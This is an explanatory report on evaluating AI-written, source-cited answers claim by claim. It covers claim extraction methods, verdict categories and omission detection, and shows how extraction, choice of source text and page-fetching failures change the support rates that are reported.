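# Checking AI-written answers against their cited sources, claim by claim: contradicted, unsupported and omitted content

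## What is checked, and the three ways an answer can fail its sources

In grounded generation, a language model writes an answer from documents that a user has supplied or a search has retrieved. The answer usually carries citations, which are links from a sentence to the page meant to support it. AI search engines and research assistants work this way. The most widely seen example is Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above the ordinary results on a Google search page, which Google says reach more than 2 billion people a month. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) collected 7,583 of these summaries and found that each cited at least one page, with a median of eight.

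A citation lets readers check an answer, but they may not do so. In one field experiment that Xu and colleagues cite, AI Overviews cut clicks to ordinary search results by 38%. So most of the time, readers assume that the summary fairly reports pages they haven't opened.

Retrieval gives the model a page, but the model then writes its own sentences, drawing on both the page and its training, and nothing in that process guarantees that they match the page. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, pointed out that developers trained most summarizers of the time to reproduce human-written summaries word by word, which does not necessarily reward faithfulness to the document. Given a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith winning the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, one system wrote, fluently and on topic, that "UKIP leader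 Nigel Goldsmith" had won the mayoralty. Current systems make subtler mistakes. One AI Overview in the sample of Xu and colleagues described Artemis II as a crewed mission that orbits the Moon, and readers could not have told from that sentence alone that, according to the cited text, the spacecraft loops around the Moon without entering orbit.

### An invented example

The source and the answer below are both invented.

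> **Source:** The trial enrolled 412 adults with migraine. Those who took the drug had 2.1 fewer headache days a month than those who took a placebo. Six people taking the drug developed liver injury.

> **Answer:** The trial enrolled 412 adults with migraine. The drug, taken twice daily, cut headaches by 3.1 days a month compared with a placebo.

Suppose that both sentences of the answer cite the source. To check them, one first has to break them into atomic claims. An atomic claim asserts one checkable fact, and a reader can understand it on its own. The answer contains three:

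- The trial enrolled 412 adults with migraine.
- The drug cut headaches by 3.1 days a month compared with a placebo.
- Patients took the drug twice daily.

The enrolment figure is a supported claim, because a reader of the cited text would accept that it follows from that text. The 3.1 days is a contradicted claim, one that cannot be true if the cited text is true, because the source gives 2.1. "Taken twice daily" is an unaddressed claim, one the source neither supports nor contradicts, because it contains nothing about dosing. "Not supported" covers every verdict other than supported, whether the claim is contradicted, unaddressed or one on which the cited sources disagree. The support rate, the share of checked claims that are supported, is one in three here.

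Finally, the answer doesn't mention the liver injuries, which are probably what a patient considering the drug would most want to know about. This is an answer omission, which means the answer leaves out important information that is in the source.

Each of the three verdicts applies to a claim in the answer, whereas an omission is source content that the answer leaves out. The checker compares each claim with the source text and gives it a verdict. If the third sentence of the source, which reports that six people developed liver injury, were deleted, the answer's three claims would get the same verdicts as before, because none of them depends on that sentence. A check that starts from the answer's claims therefore can't detect that the liver injuries were omitted, however good the checker is.

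A dangerous omission sometimes comes with a false claim that the checker can catch. If the answer had also described the drug as free of serious side effects, the checker would have marked that claim as contradicted. But when an answer doesn't mention side effects at all, there is no claim about them to check. Leaving content out can even raise the support rate. If this answer were cut to its first sentence, its rate would rise from one in three to 100%, but it would no longer report whether the drug works.

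A checker has to start from the source to find an omission. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) do this in *OmitEHR* for AI-written summaries of hospital stays. They judge each sentence of the patient's record for salience (how strongly the information belongs in the summary) and coverage (whether the summary contains it). A sentence with high salience and no coverage is a candidate omission. They regard omissions as harder to detect than invented content because "there is no fixed set of claims to verify". *CARE*, a system that flags both kinds of error in clinical text, keeps its detectors for presence and absence separate by design. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) supports this separation with measurements on AI-written clinical notes.

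### Two meanings of "omission"

The literature uses "omission" both for claims in an answer that its sources don't address and for source content that the answer leaves out. In their abstract, Xu and colleagues call omission "the dominant failure mode" of AI Overviews. They are counting claims that no cited page addresses, such as an Overview's statement that the ticket seller AXS has tickets for the Coachella festival, when none of the cited pages mentions AXS. Lin and colleagues report in their abstract that evaluations of AI-written chart summaries find omissions to be "the most common failure mode", but they mean clinical facts missing from the summary, so the two findings do not confirm each other.

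Xu and colleagues took their scheme partly from research on privacy policies, including *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Andow, Mahmud and colleagues, 2020), which compares the data that Android apps transmit with the data that their privacy policies disclose. One keyboard app sent users' phone numbers to an advertising company, and its policy didn't mention this. Andow and colleagues called this an "omitted disclosure", because the policy should have included it. Xu and colleagues compare claims in AI answers with cited pages in the same way. The label is odd there, because a page about Coachella has no duty to mention AXS. They also use "omission" in another sense, for facts in an Overview that their own software failed to extract as claims.

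The rest of this report uses *unaddressed claim* for a claim that the cited text contains no information about, whatever term the original paper used, and *answer omission* for important source content missing from the answer.

### Support is not truth

None of the verdicts establishes whether a claim is true. If patients in the invented trial did take the drug twice daily, and the model got that from another text, the claim would be true but still unaddressed. If the source has a misprint and the trial enrolled 421 people, "412" would be false but still supported. A contradicted claim can also be true if the source is wrong or out of date.

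In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) define a standard called Attributable to Identified Sources. A statement *s* meets the standard relative to a source passage *P* if a generic hearer would, with a chosen level of confidence, affirm the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". The hearer may reason a little. If a passage gives George Harrison's birth date in February 1943 and the release of his first solo album in November 1968, the hearer can conclude that, according to the passage, he was 25 when the album came out. The hearer does not judge whether the passage is right. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately exclude factuality from the standard and leave the quality of the source to a separate evaluation.

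How often unsupported additions are false depends on the system. In the news summaries that Maynez and colleagues studied, over 90% of the material that came from outside the article was wrong. Some of it was right. The Goldsmith article never gave the year of the election, but one system correctly supplied "2016", as did the journalist who wrote the reference summary. The models with the most general training had the highest share of correct additions. The 90% figure describes small summarizers from 2020, so it can't be assumed to hold for today's models. A reader who doesn't find a claim in the cited source can't use that source to check it, whether the claim is true or false.

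### Where the three verdicts come from

The split into supported, contradicted and unaddressed is older than AI search and comes from natural language inference, the study of what follows from a piece of text. In the field's early contests, the Recognizing Textual Entailment challenges, the task was mostly to decide, yes or no, whether someone who read a text would infer that a second sentence, the hypothesis, is most likely true. If so, the text "entails" the hypothesis. A pilot at the third challenge divided the "no" answers into hypotheses the text contradicts and those it neither entails nor contradicts.

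Separating contradicted claims from unsupported ones requires a definition of contradiction. Under the strict logical definition, two sentences contradict each other only if they cannot both be true. De Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning (2008), in *Finding Contradictions in Text*, found this too narrow. "Sally sold a boat to John" and "John sold a boat to Sally" are logically compatible, yet people treat them as conflicting reports. Their looser standard is that the two sentences concern the same event and are "extremely unlikely to be true simultaneously". Checking an answer also requires this looser standard. In the invented example, 2.1 days and 3.1 days could both be correct if the trial had two analyses, but nobody would read the answer that way.

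Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, turned the three-way choice into training data. They showed about 2,500 crowd workers captions of photographs, without the photographs, and asked them to write three new captions for each: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. In the example from their instructions, "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors", is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch". The workers' captions produced 570,152 labelled pairs. Other workers labelled a tenth of the pairs again and agreed least about the neutral ones. Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.60 for neutral pairs, 0.72 for entailment and 0.77 for contradiction.

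*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), a dataset for automated fact-checking, uses Wikipedia rather than a one-sentence caption as the text to check claims against. Annotators labeled 185,445 claims as Supported, Refuted or NotEnoughInfo, and had to find the evidence for the first two labels themselves. They were to use NotEnoughInfo when no amount of information in Wikipedia could settle the claim. Under the cautious guidelines on refutation, a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer does not refute "Shakira is Canadian", because people can hold two citizenships. "Not enough information" is always relative to some body of text, which for a cited answer is the cited pages. "Taken twice daily" therefore counts as unaddressed when the three-sentence source is the one cited, though the trial's full report might well support it.

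Researchers on summarization developed a similar pair of categories, but first sorted errors by their origin rather than by whether they conflict with the source. Maynez and colleagues had annotators mark every stretch of a summary that the article did not support, and found some in more than 70% of the machine-written and human-written summaries they studied. They called such a stretch an intrinsic hallucination if the writer had misused material from the article, and an extrinsic one if the material came from elsewhere. For example, one system called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor". Maynez and colleagues count this as intrinsic because the words come from the article, but the inference labels would make it neutral because the article doesn't confirm or contradict it. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) instead defines an intrinsic hallucination as one that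 contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one as one that the source can neither support nor contradict. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) keeps these definitions. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) also counts leaving out crucial details as intrinsic hallucination, which puts omissions and contradicted claims under one name.

Rashkin and colleagues' test has only two outcomes, attributable or not. *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also checks an answer against its cited source, but returns to a three-way split, with the labels attributable, contradictory and extrapolatory. An answer is extrapolatory if the reference doesn't have enough information to validate it. The paper includes examples from Microsoft's New Bing search engine. New Bing gave German unemployment in 2020 as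 4.31%, but the page it cited has 3.81%, so the answer is contradictory. It also gave a peak petrol price of $6.34 a gallon in California, but the passage quoted from the news report it cited has a national average and no figure for California, so that answer is extrapolatory. Yue and colleagues argue that the type of error tells users what has gone wrong and developers what to fix. If the page contradicts a figure, the system may need to read the page more closely. If the page doesn't address the figure, the system may need to find a better page or leave the figure out.

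There is some evidence that readers benefit as well. In a small experiment in *ETRACER* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 30 people looked for contradictions between an answer and its source documents. They found 27.9% of the contradictions with ordinary citations to whole documents, and did no better (23.4%) when the display highlighted only supporting sentences. When it also marked contradicting sentences, they found 51.9%, but still missed nearly half.

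The labels line up roughly as follows.

| Work | Supported | Contradicted | Unaddressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues | entailment | contradiction | neutral |
| Thorne and colleagues | Supported | Refuted | NotEnoughInfo |
| Maynez and colleagues | faithful | intrinsic (in part) | extrinsic, some intrinsic |
| Rashkin and colleagues | attributable | not attributable | not attributable |
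| Yue and colleagues | attributable | contradictory | extrapolatory |
| Andow and colleagues | clear, vague | incorrect | omitted |
| Xu and colleagues | clear, vague | incorrect | omitted |
| Chu and colleagues | support | contradict | irrelevant |

Andow and colleagues and Xu and colleagues have a fifth label, "ambiguous", for statements in the source material that conflict with each other.

### From an answer to a score

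In practice, the steps run in a fixed order. An extractor, usually a language model, splits the answer into atomic claims and rewrites each so that it makes sense alone. A crawler fetches the text of the cited pages. A checker, often also a language model, compares each claim with that text and returns a verdict, and the evaluator counts the verdicts. The omission check then starts from the source, picking out its salient content and looking for each item in the answer. Few projects do all of this. Xu and colleagues stop after counting 98,020 verdicts, and Lin and colleagues build only the omission check.

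## Splitting an answer into claims

A sentence in an AI-written answer often states several facts, some of them right and some wrong. For *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had people check ChatGPT's biographies against Wikipedia. The average sentence contained 4.4 facts, and about 40% of sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. A single verdict on such a sentence would either reject the correct part or accept the error. The extractor therefore splits the answer into claims before they are checked, and the support rate depends a good deal on how it splits them.

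### The steps of extraction

The extractor starts by selecting the sentences that state something checkable. In *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) had annotators sort 2,907 sentences from 500 Chinese answers to open-ended questions. The annotators classed 2,484 as facts, 258 as opinions and 64 as instructions, and the rest were mostly rhetorical questions and connecting sentences. The factual sentences yielded 4,956 claims, or about ten per answer. Some sentences need trimming before they are split into claims. For example, "iconic" should be cut from "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes" because only the numbers are checkable.

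Next, the extractor replaces pronouns and other shorthand with what they refer to. This is sometimes impossible because the text is ambiguous. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025), which introduces an extractor called Claimify, gives the example "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B." This could mean that AI advanced both fields at both companies, or one field at each. If the question and the surrounding text would lead most readers to the same interpretation, Claimify adopts it. Otherwise it discards the whole sentence, including the clear parts. Xu and colleagues instruct their extractor to skip only the ambiguous part. A wrong guess would attribute a claim to the answer that it never made, but discarded text goes unchecked.

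A claim extracted from an answer must keep any attribution. If an answer reports that John Smith said a law would take effect in July, the claim is that Smith said so. If the cited page quotes Smith and then adds that the law has been delayed, dropping "John Smith said" would turn an accurate report into a contradicted claim.

The extractor then splits the text into claims. In an example from the prompt that Xu and colleagues use, "The update adds live translation and battery improvements" becomes two claims, one for each feature. The extractor must not correct the text, because the checker would then test the corrected version and miss the original error. The prompt in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) therefore forbids correcting statements that look implausible or contradictory. It also limits the list to four claims per sentence and ten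 per answer, so much of a long answer may never be checked.

Finally, the extractor removes duplicates, including paraphrases, which are harder to find than identical claims. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) converts each claim into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and treats two claims as duplicates if their similarity is at least 0.92, where 1 means identical. It also checks that every name, date and number in the original sentence appears in at least one claim.

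### What makes a good claim

A good claim passes four tests:

- **Entailed:** if the answer is true, the claim must be true.
- **Atomic:** it states one fact.
- **Self-contained:** a reader can understand it without the answer, and it means the same as it did there.
- **Verifiable:** evidence could show it to be true or false.

Atomicity is the hardest property to define. Zhang and colleagues define an atomic claim as an indivisible minimal fact, but Metropolitansky and Larson point out that division has no clear endpoint. For example, "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" splits into one claim per state, but one could also extract "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". Metropolitansky and Larson leave atomicity out of their evaluation, partly because earlier studies had not found that it consistently improves fact-checking.

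It is also hard to judge by eye whether a claim is self-contained. "John Smith supports government regulations" seems complete, but if Smith was talking about electric vehicles on a podcast, a checker might find him opposing regulation of AI and reject the claim. Conversely, "The court helped secure Bush's presidency" is clear without naming the court, because only one court fits.

Metropolitansky and Larson test whether context missing from a claim changes its verdict. They write a second version of the claim with as much context as possible, search for evidence on each version separately, and compare the verdicts. With Google as the search engine, the verdicts differed for 11.5% to 13% of claims, depending on the extractor. Missing context probably matters less when the checker works only from the cited pages, because it can't end up on the wrong website, though it can still match a vague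 claim to the wrong passage.

### From FActScore to Claimify

FActScore established the basic method. Min and colleagues asked language models for biographies, had a model draft a list of atomic facts for each, and paid people to correct the lists and check every fact against Wikipedia. The score is the share of facts that Wikipedia supports, with every fact weighted equally. Biographies suit the method because they consist mostly of plain statements about one person. It works less well on other kinds of text. It extracts every statement, including opinions, and leaves pronouns in place, as in "His notable film credits include The Game."

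SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, was meant for a wider range of topics and added a score that rewards answers for including enough facts. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) report in *VERISCORE* that SAFE keeps FActScore's splitting prompt and adds a step that rewrites vague references and another that decides whether each claim is relevant enough to check. They found that the relevance step sometimes threw out verifiable claims, and that the earlier steps let through trivial ones such as "3.2 is a number".

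Their own extractor, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, which they define as descriptions of a single event or state, with whatever details of time, place or relation are needed to identify it. The extractor receives up to three sentences before the target sentence and one after it, so it can resolve references while it splits. Three annotators compared its claims with SAFE's and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgments. But they were told to pick the list with the most verifiable and the least unverifiable content, and VeriScore was built to leave out unverifiable content. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main measure of factuality, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

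Claimify handles selection, disambiguation and splitting in separate stages, and was the first of these extractors to skip sentences it can't interpret. Metropolitansky and Larson compared it with SAFE, VeriScore and DnD, an extractor that splits and rewrites in a single prompt. All four used the same model and processed the same Microsoft Copilot answers.

| Extractor | Claims tested for entailment | Entailed by the answer | Verifiable content captured |
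|---|---|---|---|
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% |
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% |

VeriScore's claims were almost always faithful to the answer, but they left out nearly half of its verifiable content. SAFE captured about as much verifiable content as Claimify but produced nearly twice as many claims, some of which no evidence could settle.

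### A published example

Xu and colleagues print one AI Overview with the claims extracted from it. The Overview is about the 2026 NFL Draft, where American football teams choose new players. It gives the dates, the city, two venues and a schedule, then names four broadcasters (ESPN, ABC, NFL Network and ESPN Deportes) and two streaming options. The extractor returned 13 claims, shortened here, each of which originally named the 2026 NFL Draft in full.

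1. The draft runs from April 23 to 25, 2026, in Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania.
2. Its main events are at Point State Park and Acrisure Stadium.
3. It is a three-day event.
4. The first round begins on Thursday night.
5. Rounds 2–7 follow over the next two days.
6. Round 1 is on Thursday, April 23, at 8 p.m. ET.
7. Rounds 2–3 are on Friday, April 24, at 7 p.m. ET.
8. Rounds 4–7 are on Saturday, April 25, at noon ET.
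9. ABC will broadcast the draft.
10. NFL Network will broadcast it.
11. ESPN Deportes will broadcast it.
12. NFL+ will stream it.
13. The ESPN App will stream it.

The extracted claims omit ESPN from the list of broadcasters. If the Overview had been wrong about ESPN, the checker would have had no claim to test. Even a search for dropped names might miss the omission, because "ESPN" also appears in "ESPN Deportes" and "ESPN App".

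The claim about the main events names two venues. If the cited page mentioned only Acrisure Stadium, the checker would have to give a single verdict covering both a fact the page supports and one it doesn't address. Based on the software update example in the prompt, this should have been two claims. Tran and colleagues would accept it as one, because they test for atomicity by looking for a second statement with its own subject and verb, and deliberately ignore joined nouns such as "Paris and Berlin".

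Some claims also repeat others. The claim that the draft lasts three days follows from its dates, and the claims about Thursday night and "the next two days" restate the schedule more vaguely. The claim about "the next two days" also isn't self-contained, because a reader who sees only that claim can't tell which days it means.

### How much the extractor misses

To validate the extractor, two annotators checked its output for 100 randomly chosen Overviews. They judged 24 of the 1,379 claims to be faulty: 12 were not self-contained, eight were about the source rather than the world, and four contained more than one proposition. No claim added anything that wasn't in the Overview. The annotators found so few claims with more than one proposition that they probably accepted claims like the one about the two venues.

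They also found 273 facts that the extractor had missed. Precision, the share of extracted claims that were sound, was 1,355 out of 1,379, or 98.26%. Recall, the share of all the facts that the extractor captured, was 1,355 out of 1,628, or 83.23%. The extractor missed at least one fact in 62 of the 100 Overviews and produced a wrong claim in 15. If the sample is typical, it missed roughly 19,000 facts in the full study, which checked 98,020 claims.

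This matters for the headline result, that 11% of claims were not supported. The figure describes only what the extractor captured. Suppose, hypothetically, that 30% of the missed facts were not supported either. The rate for everything in the Overviews would then be

0.832 × 11% + 0.168 × 30% ≈ 14%.

The rate would be about 9% if the cited pages supported every missed fact, and about 26% if they supported none. There's no strong reason to expect either extreme. Some omissions, like that of ESPN, look accidental. Others may come from the instruction to skip vague and ambiguous statements, and such statements may be harder to support than plain ones.

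Other manual checks also found that extractors seldom invent things. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two of its authors examined 410 claims extracted from 15 answers. They found one claim that misrepresented the answer it came from and 13 that made no sense without the answer.

Results on missed facts differ. Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026), in *VETSCORE*, inspected 120 segments of AI-written answers to veterinary questions and found no omissions. Eleven segments had other problems, mostly small shifts in meaning or incomplete splitting. Correcting these by hand and rerunning the check changed the scores of the affected segments by an average of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.006 across all 120 segments. One likely reason for the better result is that Kartáč and colleagues extract claims from about a sentence at a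 time, whereas Xu and colleagues submit a whole Overview at once, including lists and headings.

### When the parts are supported and the whole is not

Splitting can also remove an error from view. Take the invented migraine trial again, whose report states that six people taking the drug developed liver injury. Suppose an answer contains this sentence:

> Six people developed liver injury because they took the drug.

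A poor extractor might split "Six people developed liver injury because they took the drug" into "Six people developed liver injury" and "These six people took the drug". The source supports both claims, so the sentence scores 100%, but the split has dropped the unsupported claim that the drug caused the injuries. The source doesn't give the cause, or how many people on the placebo had liver injuries.

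Conditions and dates can be lost in the same way. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) uses the statement that France, as of 2026, has 64.5 million people, excluding its overseas departments. Shortened to "France has a population of 64.5 million", it becomes a different claim, which a checker could reject after finding a figure for the whole country. But if every detail stays in one claim, a single wrong year makes the whole claim false. Some sentences can hardly be split at all, such as Song and colleagues' example that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct.

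TriQua stores the core statement and its conditions separately but checks them together. The core is a triple of subject, relation and object (France, has population of, 64.5 million), with the year and the exclusion attached as qualifiers. If only the year is wrong, the core and the exclusion still earn credit. On 157 ChatGPT biographies, TriQua's scores differed from human scores by 0.082 on average, compared with 0.090 for VeriScore. The gain is small, and the human scores were themselves shares of atomic facts, which favours a method that counts small units. Liu and colleagues also describe QASemConsistency, which uses question-and-answer pairs as its units.

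Another remedy is to check the full claim after checking its parts. Dey and Collomosse (2026), in *The Warrant Gap*, had small language models break claims into who, what, when, where, why and how, and look for evidence on each. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, this was less accurate than checking the claim directly, by up to 27.6 percentage points. Adding a final step that compared the evidence with the whole claim recovered 53.2% of the lost accuracy. Dey and Collomosse attribute the loss to the rigid question slots rather than to splitting itself, so it may not occur with ordinary extractors.

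The best size of claim also depends on the checker. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, built claims containing one to 16 facts, plus some trivial fragments, and found that different checkers were most confident at different sizes. One did best with two-fact claims. Their system, DyDecomp, learns when to stop splitting by tracking whether the checker becomes more confident. It raised accuracy by an average of 0.12, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with fixed prompts. Confidence was closely correlated with correctness in their tests, though a checker can be confident and wrong.

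Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, reward their extractor for leading the checker to the right verdict and for writing good claims. Before splitting a text, the extractor has to list the relationships that must survive, such as cause, time, negation and attribution. The careless split of the liver-injury sentence skipped this step. The extractor produced an average of 8.14 claims per input, compared with 22.92 for FActScore's prompt and 1.66 for DyDecomp. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 71.75%, about two points above VeriScore's prompt and six above FActScore's prompt and DyDecomp. An extractor tuned to one checker may need retraining to work with another.

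It can be best to check short claims without splitting them. Liu and colleagues found that this was more accurate overall than any of the splitting methods they tried, including their own. One reason is that, when a claim is split, a single mistaken verdict on one part makes the whole claim fail. Long answers still need splitting if the aim is to locate the errors.

### How the choice of unit changes the support rate

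The same answer can get very different support rates depending on whether the evaluator counts claims or sentences. Suppose 89% of claims are supported and each sentence contains four claims. If the unsupported claims were distributed at random, only 63% of sentences would be fully supported (0.89 to the fourth power). In practice unsupported claims tend to cluster, so the sentence rate would be higher than 63%, but still well below 89%.

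Trivial claims raise the support rate. The invented migraine answer had three claims, of which the source supported one. An extractor that splits more finely could add that a trial took place, that it enrolled adults and that it compared the drug with a placebo. All three follow from the answer, and the source supports them. The support rate rises from one in three to four in six, although the answer is just as misleading. Song and colleagues saw SAFE split a sentence about Longwood House in this way, into four claims: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best, and that it is one of the best in the world.

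Repetition can raise or lower the support rate, because the same fact counts more than once. If the cited page listed the first round of the NFL Draft at 1 p.m., two of the 13 claims would fail and the rate would be 85%. Without the three redundant claims, one in ten would fail and the rate would be 90%. Two systems' support rates are therefore comparable only if the same extractor split both sets of answers.

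Kartáč and colleagues weight claims by potential harm instead of counting them equally. In VetScore, a model rates from 1 to 5 how much harm each claim could do if it were wrong and a vet acted on it. A claim's weight is its rating raised to the power 2.426, and the score is the supported share of the total weight. If the migraine trial's enrolment figure rates 1, the size of the effect 4 and the dosing 5, the weights are about 1, 29 and 50, and the support rate falls from 33% to about 1%. Adding the three trivial claims, each with a weight of 1, raises it only to about 5%.

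The weights add a new source of disagreement. The veterinary annotators agreed less on how much harm a claim could do than on whether it was supported, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46 compared with 0.62 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

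## Finding the source text that a claim is checked against

Once the extractor has split an answer into claims, the evaluator has to choose the text to check each claim against. This could be the passage a citation points to, the whole cited page, or every page the answer cites. The verdict on a claim can depend on this choice, so a support rate is hard to interpret without knowing which text the checker read.

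### How much source text to search

The invented migraine answer includes the claim that patients took the drug twice daily. That sentence links to a three-sentence passage in a news article, but neither the passage nor the rest of the article mentions dosing. Elsewhere, the answer cites the trial's registry entry, which lists one tablet in the morning and one in the evening.

| Text searched | Verdict | Question answered |
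|---|---|---|
| The linked passage | Unaddressed | Does the link point to the evidence? |
| The whole article | Unaddressed | Would a reader who opened the link and read to the end find the evidence? |
| Both cited pages | Supported | Do the answer's sources contain the evidence anywhere? |

Xu and colleagues search all the cited pages. Their checker also receives the passages that Google's links highlight, but only as a hint about where to look. A supported verdict in their study doesn't show that the link beside a sentence leads to the evidence. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) check each statement in AI Overviews on health questions against only the pages that Google attached to it. Their test is stricter, which is one reason not to compare the two studies' support rates directly.

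Evaluators also have to decide which sentences a citation covers. Agnoli and colleagues treat each paragraph or bullet point, with its group of links, as one statement. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 language models as research agents. They applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. If the citation was only for the last sentence, the earlier ones may look unaddressed by the source.

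Searching more text often turns unaddressed claims into supported ones, but it can also reveal conflicts. One Overview in Xu and colleagues' sample described *Good Grief* as Dan Levy's 2024 feature directing debut. It cited a Netflix page that dates the film to 2024 and a Hollywood Reporter article that dates it to 2023, so checking the year against the Netflix page alone would miss the conflict.

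*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) examined claims by AI systems that carry out research. A first audit, with a fixed budget, left 198 records unverifiable. GPT-6 Astra then rechecked them with access to the web. It classified 135 as supported and 35 as having drifted from the evidence, and left 28 unresolved. So about two-thirds of the unverifiable records had support that the first audit hadn't found. However, support elsewhere on the web doesn't mean that the sources cited in an answer support its claims.

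### When a claim needs two sources

*CiteVerifier* (Wojtasik, Dolega and Piasecki, 2025) gives the example of an answer stating that Liuzhou had a larger population than Liaoyang in 2010. One cited document gives Liuzhou's population as 3,758,700, and another gives Liaoyang's as 2,057,200. Only the two documents together support the comparison.

In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark with two measures that handle such cases. They cut the sources into 100-word passages, which people can verify more easily than whole pages, and treated each sentence of an answer as a statement. They then used a natural language inference model called TRUE to test whether the passages entailed the statement.

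- **Citation recall** is 1 for a statement that has at least one citation and whose cited passages, joined together, entail it. Otherwise it is 0, so an uncited statement scores 0.
- **Citation precision** is 1 for a citation if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. A citation is irrelevant if it doesn't support the statement alone and the other citations still support the statement without it.

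An answer's score is the average over its statements or citations. Citation recall is a kind of support rate and is unrelated to the extractor's recall.

In the example, citing the two population documents gives a recall of 1 and a precision of 1 for each citation. If the answer also cites a document that places Liuzhou near the Liu River, recall stays at 1, but average precision falls to 2/3 because that document is irrelevant. If the answer cites only the document on Liuzhou's population, recall and precision are both 0.

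Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their rule does not account for partial support. Suppose an answer compares the populations of Liuzhou and Liaoyang, citing two documents for Liuzhou's and one for Liaoyang's. Neither Liuzhou document supports the comparison alone, and the comparison is still supported if either one is removed. Both therefore count as irrelevant, and precision is one in three, although all three documents are accurate and useful.

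Joint support also causes trouble for a checker that reads documents one at a time. When Wojtasik and colleagues gave TRUE the cited documents together, it accepted 92% of the cases it should have accepted. When they gave it each document separately, it accepted only 39%. They had used TRUE to help select the test answers, so the 92% is probably too high. The additional rejections were not exactly mistakes, because a document that supports half a sentence doesn't entail the whole sentence. But an evaluator who counts them as failures will report support as missing when it is there. Onweller and colleagues score each sentence-citation pair separately, so a sentence that relies on two pages can fail against both. Splitting the sentence into atomic claims would fix this for the two population figures, but the comparison would still need both documents.

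### Matching sentence to sentence

Chu and colleagues look for evidence at the level of single sentences. Their system, eTracer, compares every sentence of an answer with every sentence of its sources. It gives each pair +1 for support, −1 for contradiction or 0 for irrelevance. For the original migraine answer and its three-sentence source, a correct map would look like this:

| Answer sentence | Source: enrolment | Source: size of effect | Source: liver injury |
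|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dosing and size of effect | 0 | −1 | 0 |

A row of zeros would mark an answer sentence that the source doesn't address. The column of zeros under liver injury marks source content that the answer doesn't use, though the map can't show whether that content is important. Because the map uses whole sentences, the −1 for the size of the effect hides the unaddressed claim about dosing. Chu and colleagues still prefer whole sentences because splitting them introduces other errors and produces units that don't match how people read.

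eTracer reads the whole answer and all of its sources at once, so it can combine evidence from several sentences. When Chu and colleagues stopped the source sentences from influencing one another, its F1 score for finding support fell from 75.6 to 57.5. This probably exaggerates the benefit, because they had trained the model with those connections in place. A similar model that they trained to judge each pair separately scored 72.3. The gain was much larger for finding contradictions (89.2 compared with 70.0), though annotators had written almost all of the contradictions for the benchmark.

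Long pages may not fit into a small checker. The one that Agnoli and colleagues use reads each page in overlapping stretches of 1,600 tokens, or roughly 1,200 words, and accepts a sentence if any one stretch supports it. It therefore can't combine evidence from distant parts of a page.

### What goes wrong when fetching pages

A checker needs a relevant passage before it can call a claim supported or contradicted. Without one, it can only call the claim unaddressed, and that verdict looks the same whether the page lacked the information or the crawler failed to fetch it. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) makes this default explicit with a program that replaces a firm verdict with "not enough information" if the verdict fails a set of evidence checks. Such a rule guards against unfounded verdicts, but it also means that most failures to fetch a page add to the count of unaddressed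 claims.

The effect can be large. Suppose that 95% of claims are supported, each by a single page, that the other 5% are unaddressed, and that the crawler misses 12% of pages. The measured support rate is then

0.95 × 0.88 ≈ 84%.

The unaddressed share more than triples, from 5% to 16%, although the answers haven't changed. Claims that several pages support are safer.

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the URLs that ten models and research agents cited. Between 5% and 18% were dead, depending on the system. Rao and colleagues then looked up each dead URL in the Wayback Machine, an archive of past web pages. If the archive had a copy, the page had existed and later gone offline. They classified URLs with no archived copy as invented, and these made up 3% to 13% of all cited URLs. The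 archive is incomplete, so some of these pages may have existed.

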